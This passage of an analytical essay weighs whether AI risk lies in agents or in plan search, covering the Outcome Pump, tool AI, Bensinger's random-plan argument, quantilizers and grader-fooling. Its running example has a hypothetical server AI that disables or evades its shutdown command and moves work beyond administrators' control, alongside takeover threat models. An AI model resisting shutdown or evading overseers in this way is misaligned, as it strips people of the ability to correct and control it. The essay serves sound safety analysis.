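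In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user holds up a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, but it automatically makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will press it. A burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

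The designers presumably assumed that a user who hasn't pressed the button is satisfied, but a dead user doesn't press it either. The pump only discarded futures in which somebody pressed the button, without ever fighting the user for control of it, and the future in which the user died was one of those left. The plan to disable the shutdown command in the server example is chosen for much the same reason.

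In the next version, the wish rules out explosions, but the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the user cares about, because nobody can predict which of the user's values will matter for the path the pump takes.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that people had misread the story as a claim that a superintelligent machine couldn't understand human values. He wrote that the story's point is how much information it takes to specify those values, and that the story isn't about an AI. Like the paperclip machine, the pump shows that harm doesn't require an agent, but it doesn't show how often harm would occur, since he chose the explosion himself. The pump also selects based on what really happens, while any plan search we could build has to rely on predictions.

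Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a real case in which a mindless search found something nobody expected. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps those that score best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio. Instead of generating its own signal, it used the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, then amplified them. It scored well because the researchers had scored only the output, not how the circuit produced it.

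A circuit like this harms nobody, but Bostrom thought that a much more powerful search could return a solution that meets its success criterion and is disastrous in every other way. He also worried that such a search might have to manage its own work intelligently, and might then start planning to get more computing power. A search could return a harmful solution without containing anything like an agent, but it would need something like one to make plans of this kind.

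### Tools that only display plans

The best-known proposal for avoiding agents comes from a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. An agent works out which action would best serve some purpose and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, and users can ignore the plan if they don't like it.

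Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps works this way because its programmers know in advance what drivers care about, such as travel time, and drivers can easily judge a route. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and no one could read them all. The tool would have to choose which to display, and it would need a good model of what its users want to know to choose well. If it also selected its explanations by how users responded to them, it would be searching for ways to influence people.

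The proposal helps most when plans are short and their harm is easy to see. If the server AI only displayed its three weekend plans, an administrator would notice the step that disables the shutdown command and cross it out. Yudkowsky's reply applies to plans that are too long or too strange for anyone to check this way, which are the plans people would most want from a superhuman planner.

AI-risk writers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. The LessWrong writer Raemon compares an oracle with an agent in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a partly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Raemon begins by suggesting that a careful researcher who has trained an AI to be honest and easy to interpret will still fail. His reason is that any AI that can do something really hard will develop inner optimizers, which are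 search processes that arise inside the system and may have their own goals.

Wentworth replies that this still misses something. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most plans don't work at all, and most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and creating something that selects its actions by their results. Such a thing takes much less information to describe than human values do, so most plans that acquire resources do so in ways that people wouldn't like. This is true before anyone chooses a plan or acts on it, so an oracle that reads out a plan from near the top of the list has the same problem as an agent that carries one out. Wentworth concludes that the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

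This comparison explains how removing the agent could leave the danger in place. But it depends on a claim about what most successful plans are like. There may be infinitely many possible plans, and as a commenter on Raemon's post pointed out, we can't say what most of them do until we decide how much weight to give each one.

### A plan drawn at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, calls it a common misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness. He counts thoughts and written text among the actions that make up a plan.

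He asks us to draw a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some existing formal language, with each plan weighted by its length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example is whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and in this case running it fast. Bensinger claims that if we pressed a button to carry out the plan, it would very probably kill everyone. He gives three reasons:

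1. The task is so hard that succeeding at it usually requires gaining a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. The plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
3. Humans are both resources and threats. A plan can find other uses for our bodies and for the food, water, air and sunlight that we need, and we might interfere, for example by building a rival AI with a different plan.

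Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority aren't, even if no one hostile wrote them. He claims that instrumental convergence, which Bostrom had described as a tendency of agents, already holds for the plans themselves.

What random plans are like would matter little in practice if AI produced nothing resembling them, so Bensinger also claims that machine learning is on course to produce things that are more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of John von Neumanns. He admits that neither is a good model of machine learning. He argues that we trust plans because the ones we know are either weak or made by human brains, and that advanced AI will produce plans that are neither. He doesn't think training on human writing changes this, since a system can predict people without being like them, just as it can predict clouds without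 being one. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that training doesn't work like a random draw and that systems trained on human data would plan more like humans do.

### How many harmful plans are there?

Even if we accept the random draw, most of the successful plans might not be lethal. A small example with invented numbers shows what this depends on.

Suppose that weighting plans by length means that every extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of coming up. There is one safe plan, L bits long, which succeeds 1% of the time. There are also N harmful variants, each of them k bits longer, which add steps like seizing resources and disabling opponents. Because of those steps, each variant succeeds 50% of the time. If we draw a plan and learn that it succeeded, the odds that it was harmful are

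(N × 2^−(L+k) × 0.5) / (2^−L × 0.01) = N × 2^−k × 50.

With k = 10 and a single harmful variant, the odds that the plan is harmful are 50/1,024, or about 0.05 to 1, which is a probability of about 5%. With 100 harmful variants, the odds are about 4.9 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The plan becomes more likely to be harmful than not at 21 variants.

A commenter on Bensinger's post raised a similar objection. He granted that a robust way of achieving something may have many slightly different versions that all succeed, which would give lethal plans more total weight. But a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world might be much longer than a simple plan with no takeover, which would give it less weight. We can't tell in advance which effect is larger.

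Ten bits is also very little, hardly more than one character of ordinary computer text. If taking over the world added 100 bits, it would take about 2.5 × 10^28 harmful variants to match the weight of the safe plan. But longer additions allow more variants. If each variant consists of the safe plan plus k extra bits, there are 2^k possible additions, and the harmful plans outweigh the safe one when more than one in fifty of those additions produces a harmful plan that works. Other additions would leave the plan safe, and those add to the weight of the safe plans. So we would need to know what share of possible additions turn a plan into a working takeover. Bensinger's three reasons explain why harmful plans might succeed more often, which is where the factor of 50 comes from, but they don't establish that share.

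That factor can change enormously with task difficulty. The odds below still assume k = 10 and harmful variants that succeed half the time.

| How often the safe plan succeeds | Odds of harmful to safe, 1 variant | Odds of harmful to safe, 100 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| One time in a million | 490 | 49,000 |

This supports Bensinger's insistence that the task be superhumanly ambitious. If safe plans almost never work, a single harmful variant can be enough. But the harmful plans also have to work. One reader objected that a plan wouldn't include overpowering humanity if that were unlikely to succeed or would take too many resources. If each of the 100 variants succeeded only 0.1% of the time, and the safe plan 1% of the time, the odds would be about 0.01 to 1. The argument is therefore strongest if ordinary methods are hopeless and taking over is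 fairly easy.

The commenter who raised plan length also suspected Bensinger of assuming, without saying so, that the AI would try to *maximize* its chance of achieving whole-brain emulation. This objection matters more for the restatement as a whole. In the example above, a process that always picked the plan most likely to succeed would choose a harmful plan every time, even with only one variant, because 50% is more than 1%. The random draw would choose it about 5% of the time. A search that stopped at the first plan that seemed good enough could behave like either process, depending on which plans it tended to generate first.

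Bensinger's own explanations suggest that the suspicion is partly right, because in this exchange he drops the agent but still relies on something close to a maximizer. Another reader compared him to a hunter-gatherer who hears about modern airlines and concludes that nobody could build them without enslaving large parts of society. Bensinger answered that his argument doesn't come from a failure to imagine a peaceful way. He thinks that sufficiently powerful optimization behaves, for practical purposes, like maximizing, and that this is dangerous when the thing being maximized leaves out what we value.

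### Plans that build something to do the planning

Another commenter thought Bensinger was probably right about random plans, but for a reason that made the argument nearly circular. He expected the short plans to look like "run this program on a large cluster of computers, then do what it tells you", where the program is an extremely capable AI. Random plans would then be dangerous because they start dangerous AIs, but the argument was supposed to establish that such AIs are dangerous.

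Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills us. He argued that most short plans that succeed at hard tasks would still be lethal, whether they work through an AI or through an AI that builds another AI. This is a fair defense of his conclusion, but the plan version of the argument was supposed to show that danger doesn't require an agent, and in these plans an agent still does the damage.

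Soares gave a reason to expect this in a comment on Raemon's post. Reality is too large and chaotic to write down a complete plan in advance. A biologist decides on the next experiment after seeing the last result, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result. With three possible results per experiment, 20 experiments end in 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion. The plan would also have to include the new theories the biologist might develop along the way, even for results that never occur. A plan that says "hire a biologist" is much shorter, which is why Soares calls reasoners a way of compressing plans.

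He concluded that an oracle asked to do something really hard can respond in only four ways:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It returns a plan that involves running a reasoner, and then people have to make that reasoner safe.
- It asks for new observations as they arrive and each time returns a single next step that people can't easily understand. In that case they have to make the oracle itself safe.

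Other commenters tested his claim on chess, asking whether a superhuman oracle could write a book of moves that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players ever. The book would have to keep Carlsen on lines where his replies are predictable. One commenter took an opening with heavily forced replies and multiplied the frequencies with which players choose each expected move. He found about a 20% chance that a game would still follow the book after six moves, and he thought the book would need to cover about thirty moves. A participant who had been hopeful gave up on the idea.

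Soares allowed for exceptions. He thought an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, and he agreed that some plans can be shortened without including a full reasoner. But he knew of no such plan for the drastic act that Yudkowsky considered necessary to stop others from building dangerous AI.

If Soares is right, the plan version of the argument has trouble with both contained and ambitious problems. A plan that someone can write out completely will usually be for a fairly contained problem. A plan for something as ambitious as whole-brain emulation would probably set up a system that keeps making decisions, and whether the plan is dangerous would depend largely on that system's aims. Even if the search that found the plan had no goals, we would still need to explain where the new system's goals come from, as we would for any other agent.

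### How hard does the task have to be?

In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo also questioned the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time. It clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring resources, but Ngo was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. Whether it works for curing cancer must therefore depend on something other than its structure.

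Commenters proposed that a task is safe when it is easy enough and isolated enough from the rest of the world. A chess program, for example, does search over plans, since it looks for moves and evaluates their results, but it can only consider positions on a board. Ngo found this sensible but incomplete. He asked why danger should begin at the difficulty they had in mind rather than at half or ten times that difficulty, and nobody gave him a number.

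The limits on what a search can output may matter more than how difficult the search is. One commenter compared two systems that look for a cure for cancer. The first can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into patients. In principle, the mixture could contain tiny robots that seize power and then do the research, but this would take an enormous number of coordinated parts, and a mixture that cures cancer directly would probably be much easier to find. A more realistic worry is a mixture that kills both the cancer and the patient. The second system writes a program to run on a server. Any program that helps a cancer patient already has to obtain money, laboratories and people's cooperation, so seizing more power is a much smaller addition.

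Another commenter gave an example of a search that seems safe even with unlimited computing power. It would test every arrangement of 100 atoms in a perfect physical simulation and return the smallest that works as a simple logic gate. This would be far beyond any human chemist. But the simulation contains only those atoms in a vacuum, so the search can't favor an arrangement for its effects on people, and 100 atoms can't contain an AI.

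These cases seem to refute the claim that any powerful search for a hard result is dangerous. They don't refute Bensinger, because whole-brain emulation involves factories, money and people. But they suggest we should ask what a plan is allowed to act on, as well as how hard its goal is to reach. Companies would still want the less restricted systems, because they could do a much wider range of work.

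### Agents or problems

Ngo also objected to Bensinger directly, calling an early version of the argument on Twitter a terrible way to present the basics. "I'm worried about agents which try to achieve goals", he wrote, and he couldn't see how Bensinger could call this central worry a misconception.

A commenter on the finished post defended Bensinger's emphasis. He agreed that newcomers might find the post hard to follow, but thought they often go wrong by treating instrumental convergence as a fact about agents. If it is a fact about problems, they should learn this at the start.

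Bensinger's own reason is practical. He wants people to see that turning a plan-executor into a plan-recommender doesn't solve the whole problem. Someone who thinks the danger is in the program will be tempted to treat it like a lion, which can't hurt anyone from inside a cage. They will propose that the AI only recommend plans, with no way to act on them. But if the danger is in the sequence of actions, it remains when humans carry out those actions, because the plan still didn't come from a human mind.

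He seems right that confining the AI isn't enough, since a recipe for a virus is dangerous whether a robot or a graduate student follows it. But Ngo's emphasis captures an agent's ability to respond to correction, which a written plan lacks. Suppose the server AI hands over its plan and an administrator deletes the step that disables the shutdown command. The rest of the plan goes ahead without that step. An agent pursuing the same uptime goal might notice that the command still works and look for another way to block it, such as moving the servers' work to machines the administrator doesn't control. People may have to correct an agent repeatedly rather than once, and it can learn from each correction what to avoid or hide.

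The Outcome Pump is misleading about persistence. It has no goals, but it behaves as persistently as any agent could, because it selects among complete histories, including the user's attempts to interfere. A real plan search has to predict those attempts before it finishes, and it can't react to anything it missed once someone starts carrying out the plan. To get the pump's persistence, someone would have to keep rerunning the search as events unfold and act on each result. That whole process would be an agent in every way that matters here, even if each search had no goal beyond the question it was given.

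### Who reads the plan, and who carries it out

A plan with no agent behind it does nothing until somebody acts on it, so its danger depends largely on whether people can recognize the harm before acting. In their conversation, Wentworth and Raemon doubted that people could. They thought there might be only one good plan among a vast number of bad ones, whereas an optimistic researcher imagines asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Training the oracle to produce plans that seem reasonable might help, but it might also produce harmful plans that look reasonable.

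One commenter replied that rarity isn't a fundamental obstacle. Picking out something that makes up 1% of the plans takes about 7 bits of information, and 0.00000001% takes about 33, which isn't hopeless. If people can judge plans, developers can train a model to imitate those judgments and use it to guide the search. Another commenter objected that the judgments might be too slow. If checking a plan takes ten hours and one in a hundred million is good, people would need roughly 100,000 years to find the first good one. The first commenter answered that people don't need to wait for a perfect plan. They can say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is wrong, and training can use that feedback to improve the next attempt. Researchers had already used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

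This works only if the judges are reliable. Suppose that for every good plan there are B harmful ones, and that a reader mistakes a harmful plan for a good one with probability e. If the reader always recognizes the good plan, the plans that pass will include B × e harmful ones for each good one. A commenter worked this out for a reader who makes one such mistake in a million:

- If B is 100, the ratio is 0.0001, so 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one.
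- If B is 10^50, then 10^44 harmful plans pass for every good one.

More checks would help a great deal if they were independent. Two checks that each miss one harmful plan in a million would together miss only one in a trillion, and nine would reduce even the larger figure to about one harmful plan for every 10,000 good ones. But reviewers tend to miss the same things. If a plan relies on chemistry that none of them understands, the ninth reviewer will probably approve it for the same reason as the first. No one knows what B is for any real planner, and it might be small if the planner learned from human work. On this point the plan version is a conditional argument about what would follow if harmful plans vastly outnumbered safe ones. Bensinger's random draw doesn't establish whether they would in practice.

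People can also notice trouble while carrying out a plan. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that humans have executed many plans and none has killed everyone. The scientists who built the atomic bomb first checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. He expected humans working with slightly superhuman AI to be about as safe as other scientists if they kept the usual reviews. He thought the danger would come from an automated laboratory that planned and ran its own research at the push of a button. This is a good reply to the button in Bensinger's example, which removes every chance to stop halfway. It is weaker against a plan whose early steps look harmless, or one that only works if people hurry.

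Competition partly determines whether people keep those reviews. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents tend to outcompete tools. An AI that has to wait for a person to approve each action is slower than one that acts by itself, and a stock trading firm that approved every trade by hand would lose to its competitors. He also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how to use its computing time will usually improve faster than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent may therefore be better than a tool even at producing plans.

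Gwern's argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A new drug has to go through years of trials, so a company loses little by spending a month reading the plan for making it. But if a database fails at night, it stays down until an administrator reads the AI's plan, so the company has a good reason to let the AI restart it without asking.

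## How much does the danger depend on where plans come from and how hard they are selected?

Every plan search proposes plans and then chooses among them. The base distribution is how likely the search is to propose each plan. Selection pressure is how strongly the search favors plans that score well. For the server AI, the base distribution might be the weekend plans that experienced administrators tend to write, and a program might select among those plans by comparing their predicted uptimes.

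People use the word "search" for very different amounts of selection. An AI that acts on its first workable idea hardly selects at all if most of its ideas work. An AI that drafts 100 plans and keeps the best one is selecting more. An AI that finds the best of all possible plans selects so strongly that its choice doesn't depend on which plans were likely to come up.

Suppose one in a million of the administrator's plans would disable the shutdown command. An AI that drafts 100 plans has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of drafting one that does, because the chance that at least one of N drafts is harmful is at most N times the chance for a single draft. An AI that drafts ten million plans will draft about ten harmful ones, and if it scores plans only on uptime, it will probably pick one of them. Both AIs use the same source of plans and the same scoring rule.

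### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design with a guarantee in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer then falls between a person and a maximizer. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action that the person would ever take.

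The guarantee takes two steps. Let D(a) be the chance of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its chance under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total chance of q under D. The quantilizer drops everything else and scales these up until they add to 1, which multiplies each by 1/q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

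expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution)/q.

If one plan in a million from the base distribution is harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks a harmful plan at most one time in 10,000, however bad the utility function is. Even if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%, the risk rises only a hundredfold. A maximizer with the same faulty utility function might choose a harmful plan every time.

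Nobody can improve on this guarantee without knowing more about the harm. *When to use quantilization* explains why with a hypothetical adversary who decides where the hidden harm lies. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base distribution does, the adversary can put all the harm on that action. Ordinary maximizers are vulnerable to this, and so is an AI that maximizes a mixture of usefulness and resemblance to people, because it too tends to settle on one action.

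MIRI presents the quantilizer as a more precise form of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A common objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since this is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer would rarely build one if the people it imitates would rarely do so.

Quantilization gives the best guarantee only in some cases. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the part the designer wrote down and the part the designer left out. He assumes that the human demonstrations do reasonably well on the omitted part, as when a teacher forgets to list some mistakes but rarely makes them. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when an action can be far worse than it looks but not far better. When it can be far better but not far worse, either pure imitation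 or pure maximizing gives a better one. If it can be any amount better or worse, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case fits an AI with a fully general, autonomous job, because even ordinary human actions can have enormous consequences later.

Carey also tried the method on three small control problems, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. An AI trained to maximize this score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers, which learned from human play, did better than the maximizers by the true standard in all three problems. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in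 the other two problems, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments therefore support limiting selection more than they support quantilizing as the way to do it.

MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate decisions can raise the chance of a particular sequence of actions by a factor of up to 10^10, so even a base risk of one in a million could become large. Choosing a whole weekend's plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but the AI then can't respond to what happens on Saturday. A reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, adds that training a quantilizer is still an open problem.

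### What a hard task adds

Taylor's bound applies when we decide in advance how much to select. The restated argument instead supposes that the AI succeeds at something hard and asks what its plan is likely to be. A similar bound covers this case. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(harm given success) = P(harm and success)/P(success) ≤ P(harm)/P(success).

All the probabilities on the right come from the base distribution. If an AI keeps drawing plans until one works, the plan it ends up with follows exactly the distribution on the left. Taking the first workable plan is therefore mild selection when the task is easy and severe selection when it is hard.

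With a base risk of one in a million, the bound works out as follows.

| Share of proposed plans that succeed | Most that the chance of harm can be, given success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | no limit |
| 1 in a billion | no limit |

Once success is rarer than harm, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so every probability satisfies the inequality and the low rate of harm among the planner's ordinary proposals no longer protects us. For the restated argument, a task is therefore "sufficiently hard" when those proposals succeed at it less often than they cause harm.

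It also partly answers Ngo's question about why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. The threshold depends on the planner as well as the task, so there is no single level. If one in a thousand of a planner's proposals is harmful, the bound stops limiting the risk at tasks where one plan in a thousand works. Making the planner a thousand times safer moves that point to tasks where one plan in a million works.

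But losing the bound doesn't make harm likely, because harmful plans also have to work, as in Bensinger's random draw. If one plan in a million is harmful and one in a billion succeeds, harmful plans would have to succeed one time in 2,000 to make up half of the successful plans.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* ranks all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work. Reading from the top of that list is an extreme case, because it means selecting as hard as possible with no base distribution. Real planners have a base distribution, and a good one can replace selection. If an experienced chemist's proposals work one time in ten, a company can get a working synthesis from her after about ten tries, and its risk is at most ten times that of one of her ordinary proposals. A process that writes random chemical instructions might need a trillion tries.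 Two equally capable planners can therefore differ enormously in how much we can infer from their success about the danger of their plans.

### Do trained models propose human-like plans?

Bensinger's random draw weights plans by length, and its base distribution has nothing to do with people. It probably almost never produces a working plan for whole-brain emulation, so the bound gives no protection. His argument applies to real AI only if trained models resemble this kind of draw more than they resemble human planners.

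Quintin Pope disagreed in a Twitter reply that Bensinger copied into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors, and Pope said this is nothing like drawing at random from all the networks that perform well. He also argued that Bensinger's description of AI as layers of search fits human brains, since evolution selected brains that then learn by trial and error, yet human plans don't look random. Pope doubted that a general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from those of the brain.

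Some commenters defended the comparison with a random draw. One cited evidence that ordinary training favors roughly the same networks as setting the connections at random until a network performs well. Others thought Pope had misread "random", which they said was never meant to exclude a preference for simple solutions. Pope answered that we can describe any training process as a random draw with some preference built in, including the process that produces human planners. The description therefore can't support a prediction of doom until somebody says what the preference is and how it differs from the one in the human process.

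Pope seems right about this. The exchange also conflates sampling a network through training with sampling plans from that network. Training could pick almost at random among the networks that predict human writing well, and they might all still propose the plans that people usually write.

One commenter asked why Bensinger's side had to describe the difference precisely, and why anyone would expect an AI to propose the same kinds of plans as us if its preferences among plans differed from ours at all. Pope replied that people also differ from each other in this way without being completely at odds. He gave the example of split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate normally but who don't all have alien values. He also said that training on human data makes a network's tendencies at least somewhat human. Another participant thought the differences among people were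 a poor guide to how an AI would differ from us, because an artificial network lacks features of biology and culture that all humans share. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expected things to go well.

The most confident defender of human-like AI argued that a language model is a distillation of human thought, much as one network trained on another's outputs becomes a copy of it. An opponent replied that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could learn from the same data by simulating whole worlds with people in them, without thinking as a person does. The defender accepted that the ideal predictor could produce dangerous plans if someone attached the wrong goal to it. But he argued that the text a model learns from already contains plans and value judgments, so developers have a good deal of control over what it learns to propose.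 He had never claimed that human-like thinking was enough for safety, since people aren't reliably aligned with one another either.

Bensinger hadn't replied to Pope's objection when he copied it over, but his post contains an answer, which is that a system can predict people without being like them. He thinks most ways of imitating people extremely well involve a complicated and alien process that happens to be good at imitation and may be good at much else. He adds that it isn't obvious to him that systems like GPT could ever become capable enough to build a whole-brain emulation.

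Even if he is right, the bound requires that the *proposals* resemble ours, whatever produces them. Another commenter made nearly this point, arguing that we can ask a predictor what plan a human would write for X, rather than for a plan that achieves X, and then follow it. Bensinger would then have to explain why plans of that kind tend to be dangerous. But no human has ever written a working plan for whole-brain emulation. If we ask for the plan a human would write, we will probably get one that fails, and if we keep asking until one works, we are selecting again. An alien process inside the predictor would matter most here, because its proposals for tasks that no human has done might stop looking human.

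Pope expected that a full study of how far brains and artificial networks converge would find evidence on both sides, with slightly or moderately more for convergence, and that the consequences for safety would be unclear. Even this modest conclusion means Bensinger needs to argue for the random draw rather than treat it as the default.

### Imitation or search?

In a related argument, one LessWrong commenter distinguished three sources of a system's abilities. Programmers can write them in by hand, the system can learn to choose actions by their results, or it can imitate others who choose actions that way. The commenter placed GPT-3 in the last group because people search for things that work and describe them in writing, and the model learns to write the same descriptions without repeating the search. The commenter thought that imitation with some tuning could match the best human in every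 field but not go far beyond, because copying gives a system no way to extend what it has copied. On this view, going further would require choosing actions by their results, and the classic arguments about AI risk would apply to systems that did so.

Other readers disagreed about the limit. One pointed out that a similar model trained on protein sequences becomes good at predicting proteins without imitating any planner. The commenter replied that evolution had already done the searching. Another reader expected that learning to predict enough text would itself produce general intelligence, and that such models could become far better than people.

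Beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the leading companies have trained language models with much more reinforcement learning, which selects by results. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This could just make the model use its best existing strategies more often, or it could create strategies the model would never have proposed before.

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the same models before that training. With enough attempts, often tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made good solutions more frequent,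 while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve at all.

Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks, and reached a different conclusion. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. But on some mathematics tasks, the range of problems it could solve shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

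These results matter because the bound depends on how often the original model solves the problem. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, then keeping only its successes raises the share of harmful solutions by a factor of at most 200. That is mild selection, and the problem isn't hard in the sense that the restated argument needs. If the original model never solves the problem in any number of attempts we can practically make, we have no useful bound. The answer therefore probably differs from task to task. Both results also come from open models much smaller than those the leading companies sell.

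Training also does more than keep successes. It can settle on one winning strategy and drop the others, and if that strategy was very rare at first, training has increased its chance by far more than 200 times. Developers often discourage this by penalizing the model for drifting away from its original behavior. In a standard form of this penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a chance proportional to

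(original chance) × exp(reward/β),

where β sets how strong the penalty is. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. A base risk of one in a million could then rise to about 2%. This is a bound of the same kind as Taylor's, but a much looser one than q = 1% provides, and a developer who weakens the penalty to get a more capable model loosens it further.

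The appeal to imitation has weakened since 2024 but is still relevant. Today's models still start from human text, which gives them a far better base distribution than Bensinger's random draw. But we can't judge the risk from the finished model's behavior alone, because a model that succeeds on its first try may appear to select nothing when the selection happened during training.

### Searching for a good rating

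Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that much thinking about AI safety assumes a needlessly dangerous way of selecting plans. In many proposals, an actor suggests plans, a grader rates them, and developers try to make the actor care about getting high ratings. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. An actor that cares only about the estimate has no reason to prefer a plan that makes diamonds over one that fools the grader, and fooling the grader can score higher. Turner thought it about 95% likely that nobody would train a grader that could resist being fooled by an equally capable actor.

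Suppose, as in the server example, that the grader badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the best has about a 3 in a million chance of encountering an overrated one. A search through a billion plans will find about a thousand overrated plans and choose one of them, because they have the highest ratings. An actor that wants high ratings is more dangerous still, because it will learn which plans the grader overrates and propose those first.

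Turner contrasts this with a child whose mother wants him to work hard at school. The child gains by deceiving her if she makes him care about her *judgment* that he is working hard, but not if she makes him care about working hard. Turner imagines the child who cares about working hard meeting his friends before class. When they start talking about a video game, he predicts that he will still be thinking about it during mathematics, so he finds an excuse to leave. He has chosen a plan for its result, but he never looked for the plan that he would rate most highly, and a plan that merely tricked him into believing he had worked hard would fail by his own standards.

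Turner thinks an agent can plan without searching for whatever gets the highest score. Its values can influence which plans it thinks of, and a sensible agent would avoid thinking at length about plans likely to mislead it. He also distinguishes how an agent plans from how it is graded during training, since a developer can reward an AI for touching a diamond without making it care about the reward.

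Shah replied that this moves the problem to how the child got his values. The mother might instead raise a child who values challenges and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, a developer might reward an AI for a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds and so teach it to value pictures. The AI would then pursue pictures as effectively as Turner wanted it to pursue diamonds. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because a capable agent's plans aren't random and we have to ask what produced them.

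Turner answered that values, unlike a grader, don't have to be perfect. A single overrated plan can ruin a search through every possible plan, whereas a person can love someone imperfectly for decades without the imperfection taking over. Shah accepted that slightly wrong values might do little harm but thought the same could be true of a slightly wrong grader if the actor couldn't find its mistakes.

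Another participant pointed out that Turner was describing how a mind should work, while Shah was asking how anyone would build it. Turner argues convincingly that a capable planner need not look for errors in its own standards, which removes one reason to expect every strong planner to go wrong. But Shah's objection about how to build such a mind still holds. An AI that values pictures of diamonds isn't trying to fool anybody, and it may be very good at getting those pictures because it chooses its plans sensibly.

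## Do planners that do not maximize still tend to seek power?

Every version of the restated argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown help with very many different goals. Omohundro and Bostrom supported it with examples like the chess robot, most of which were maximizers. If the claim held only for maximizers, the restated argument would lose its main reason for expecting a planner to conflict with people. Two sets of theorems suggest that the claim holds more widely, but instead of maximization they assume that the planner chooses actions by their outcomes and that its possible goals are spread evenly over those outcomes. Most of the dispute is about the second assumption.

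### Four outcomes

Suppose the server AI has two options on Saturday night. Option A is to let the administrator shut the servers down, which leads to one outcome. Option B is to block the shutdown, which lets the AI choose one of three outcomes. It can keep the servers running as they are, move their work to rented machines, or use them for something else. We don't know how the AI values the four outcomes, so we assign them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in each of the 24 possible orders and count how often different planners choose A.

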